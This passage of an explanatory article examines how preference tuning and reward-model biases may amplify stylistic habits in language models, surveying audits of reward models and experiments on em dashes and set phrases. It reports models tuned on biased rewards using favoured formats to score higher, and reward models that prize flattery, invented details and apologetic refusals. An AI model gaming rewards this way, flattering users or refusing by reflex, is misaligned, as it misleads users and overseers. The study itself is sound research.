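DPO implicitly optimises the same objective. It trains the model so that β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which takes the place of the reward, is larger for preferred answers than for rejected ones.

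The calculation illustrates how amplification could work, but it doesn't estimate what happened to any real model. Treating all 4,039 ratings in the experiment as independent gives a 95% interval for the preference of about 50.9% to 53.9%, which at a penalty of 0.05 corresponds to anything from a twofold to a 23-fold rise in the odds. The real uncertainty is greater because each participant rated many pairs. The two texts in each pair also differed in many words, so the preference can't be attributed to "nuanced" or any other single word. Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and a reward model may exaggerate a slight preference or miss it.

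Hahm and colleagues point out that a preference label doesn't record why an answer won, so training can also amplify a word that tends to appear in better answers, even if raters don't like the word itself.

### What reward models favour

Several developers have published reward models, so researchers can test directly what these favour. The best method is to score pairs of texts that differ in only one respect. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite one answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions were rewrites. They scored the pairs with four open reward models and three commercial models acting as judges, and collected three human judgements of each pair.

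The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. People mostly shared the strong preference for lists, since the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Human judgements are therefore needed to tell whether people share a reward model's preference, because a strong preference can match theirs while a weaker one doesn't.

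Bharadwaj and colleagues also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Even a fairly small imbalance may therefore have been enough to teach the reward models to favour jargon. The researchers then added examples in which the answer with the feature loses, and tuned the reward models on them. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. New data can therefore weaken a preference, though the original imbalance may not have been its only source.

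*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives more direct evidence that data can make a model favour certain outputs. The experiment started with preference data that had no format bias and added biased examples, which made up less than 1% of the total. The resulting reward models strongly favoured the chosen formats, and language models tuned with them used those formats to score higher.

These audits test features that the researchers chose in advance. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model look for new ones. It reads a set of answers with their rewards and proposes attributes that might raise the score. Other models then rewrite answers to add or remove each attribute while changing as little else as possible. The strength of the bias towards attribute A is the average difference in reward:

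R(A) = E[r(answer with A) − r(answer without A)]

The program keeps attributes that the reward model favours but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dislikes. It then proposes variations on them and repeats the process.

They ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time topped a leading benchmark for reward models. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which the search found through an answer with a typo. For questions about events that never happened, the reward model also favoured answers with invented details, while the judge preferred these only 15.6% of the time.

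A reward model's preferences can depend on the topic. Skywork-V2-8B favoured lists in answers to how-to questions but not across a broad mixture of prompts, so an audit on general prompts could miss a reward that affects only one topic.

Other audits have found biases in reward models that could plausibly affect word choice. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examined 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral-based reward model and identified possible biases towards redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five strong reward models and found a bias towards the styles of particular language models, as well as the known biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. A model tuned using a reward model with this style bias could pick up another model's style without training on its text.

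*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) comes closest to a complete audit of single words. It used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a prompt. However, a word's score as a complete answer may be a poor guide to its effect in the middle of a paragraph.

The preference data can be audited too. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences for features that predict which answer people preferred. Among the safety questions, the strongest predictor was an apologetic refusal (odds ratio 161). A reward model trained on data like these could easily learn to reward the apology as well as the refusal.

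A bias in a reward model doesn't always affect the model that developers tune with it. Ideal training multiplies the model's existing probabilities, so a reward for triple spacing does almost nothing if the model almost never wrote triple spaces before tuning. DPO has no separate reward model to audit. Its implicit reward is β times the change in an answer's log-probability, so measuring it restates the change without explaining it. The auditor has to examine the preference pairs instead.

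### Rival explanations for the em dash

Several explanations can fit the same outputs when there are no training records. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) proposes that language models overuse em dashes because their training data contain so much Markdown, a markup language that uses hyphens for list items and dividing lines. On this account, the base model learns that dashes mark boundaries, and tuning then strengthens or weakens the tendency to use them.

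Freeburg asked twelve tuned models for 1,000-word essays on ten topics, first without restrictions and then with an instruction to write plain prose without Markdown. The instruction removed almost all headings, lists and bold text from every model's essays, but its effect on dashes varied widely.

| Model | Dashes per 1,000 words, no restriction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
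| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 | 0 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate was within the range of individual human writers.

Freeburg considers two rival explanations. The training data may include many nineteenth-century books, which used more dashes, or raters may associate dashes with educated writing. Freeburg argues that the second can't explain why dashes persist despite the instruction when other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist in the same way. But the study counted only dashes and Markdown features, not semicolons. The instruction also named headings, bullet points, bold text and lists but not dashes, so a model that followed it literally would keep its dashes whatever their origin.

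Freeburg compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to separate the effect of tuning from that of the training data. The base version produced four dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per 1,000, and the tuned version produced none. The base count is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.13 to 1.25 per 1,000 words. If tuning had changed nothing, all four dashes would have appeared in just one version's text, base or tuned, about 13% of the time. Tuning still likely lowered the rate, because tuned Llama models also produced no dashes in about 40,000 words of other essays, but the size of the drop is very uncertain.

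Freeburg contrasts this fall with OpenAI's models, in which tuning supposedly raised the rate to 14.03. That figure comes from GPT-4.1's 5,000-word essays on three topics. In two sets of 1,000-word essays, the same model's rates were 10.62 and 11.51. More importantly, nobody outside OpenAI can test the base version of GPT-4.1, so its results, unlike Llama's, don't show a change. Tuning might have raised the rate, or the base model might already have used many dashes.

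Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test. If a model uses many dashes, tuning could have amplified the tendency, and if it uses few, tuning could have suppressed it. A better test would be to train a base model on text with very little Markdown. If the theory is right, that model should use few dashes before any tuning. Some of the dashes may also have been intended. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted their frequency in response to users' preferences.

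*Artificial Epanorthosis* offers even weaker evidence for a cause, and calls the attribution of "not X but Y" to preference tuning "inferential". It compares tuned Claude models with human writing. In speeches, the models used the construction 33.5 times per 10,000 words, against 14.9 for people (p = 0.03). In informal answers to questions, the rates were 1.3 for the models and 8.2 for people (p = 0.05). Neither difference is statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons across the seven genres tested. The low rate in informal answers is also hard to reconcile with any simple claim that raters reward the construction everywhere.

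The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning on plain examples cut the construction from 75.4 to 1.7 occurrences per 10,000 words in an open Qwen model's Italian output. This shows that tuning can remove the habit, but not whether the habit came from preference tuning or from web pages. In an earlier attempt, the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9 after DPO on 570 pairs in which the plain version was preferred. The rise is small and the paper gives no significance test for it, but it is a reason not to assume that preference tuning always moves a model toward the preferred examples.

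### Ranking the evidence for a cause

Timing is the weakest evidence for a cause because it rules out the fewest alternatives. "Goblin" became more common after GPT-5.1 launched, but a launch can change the weights, the system prompt and the decoding settings together, as well as who uses the service and what they ask.

A change concentrated in one condition is better evidence because a general trend would affect every condition. The 78-fold difference let OpenAI single out one personality from everything that had changed. But it couldn't show whether the personality's prompt made the model mention goblins or the personality's training had taught the model to do so. The words also became more common without the prompt, so the prompt couldn't be the whole explanation.

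An auditor can compare copies of a model from before and after each stage of training, holding the prompt and decoding settings constant to rule them out as causes of a change. The Olmo 3 study used such copies, but it could not fully separate the effects of the training method at each stage from those of the dataset and starting point.

An audit of the rewards or the data can identify a specific cause within a training stage. It is most convincing when it uses matched pairs and a stage comparison has already shown that the change happened in that stage. The audit and the stage comparison can also disagree. In the study of the Mandarin "not X but Y" construction, DPO made the construction more common although the preference data didn't clearly favour it. Without an audit, the researchers might have attributed the increase to the judges.

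The strongest evidence comes from retraining the model with only the suspected cause removed. If the change disappears in several runs, that cause was necessary for it under those conditions. OpenAI's fixes don't provide this evidence, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data together, and its account includes no results from a model trained after both fixes.

Reusing a model's outputs as training data makes such a test harder to design. The Nerdy reward may have started the habit, and the fine-tuning data could have kept it going. A full test would need four versions of the training, with the reward kept or removed and the creature words left in the data or filtered out. If "goblin" became rare only when both were gone, either one would have been enough to keep it common, and an experimenter who removed only the reward would have wrongly concluded that it played no part.

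Removing a suspected cause can also produce a new side effect. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward can shift training pressure towards other biases that correlate with it. Correcting for length, for example, may lead to more flattery or more confident wording. A retrained model might likewise stop mentioning goblins and start mentioning something else, so the experimenter should count the suspect word and also compare the model's whole vocabulary with the original's.

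Few outsiders can afford to retrain a large model, and they don't have the training data for a closed one. But they can usually tell when a change happened and whether it is concentrated in one condition. For open models such as Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released intermediate checkpoints and training data, outsiders can also compare training stages, audit the data and repeat a single stage of tuning on a small version of the model.
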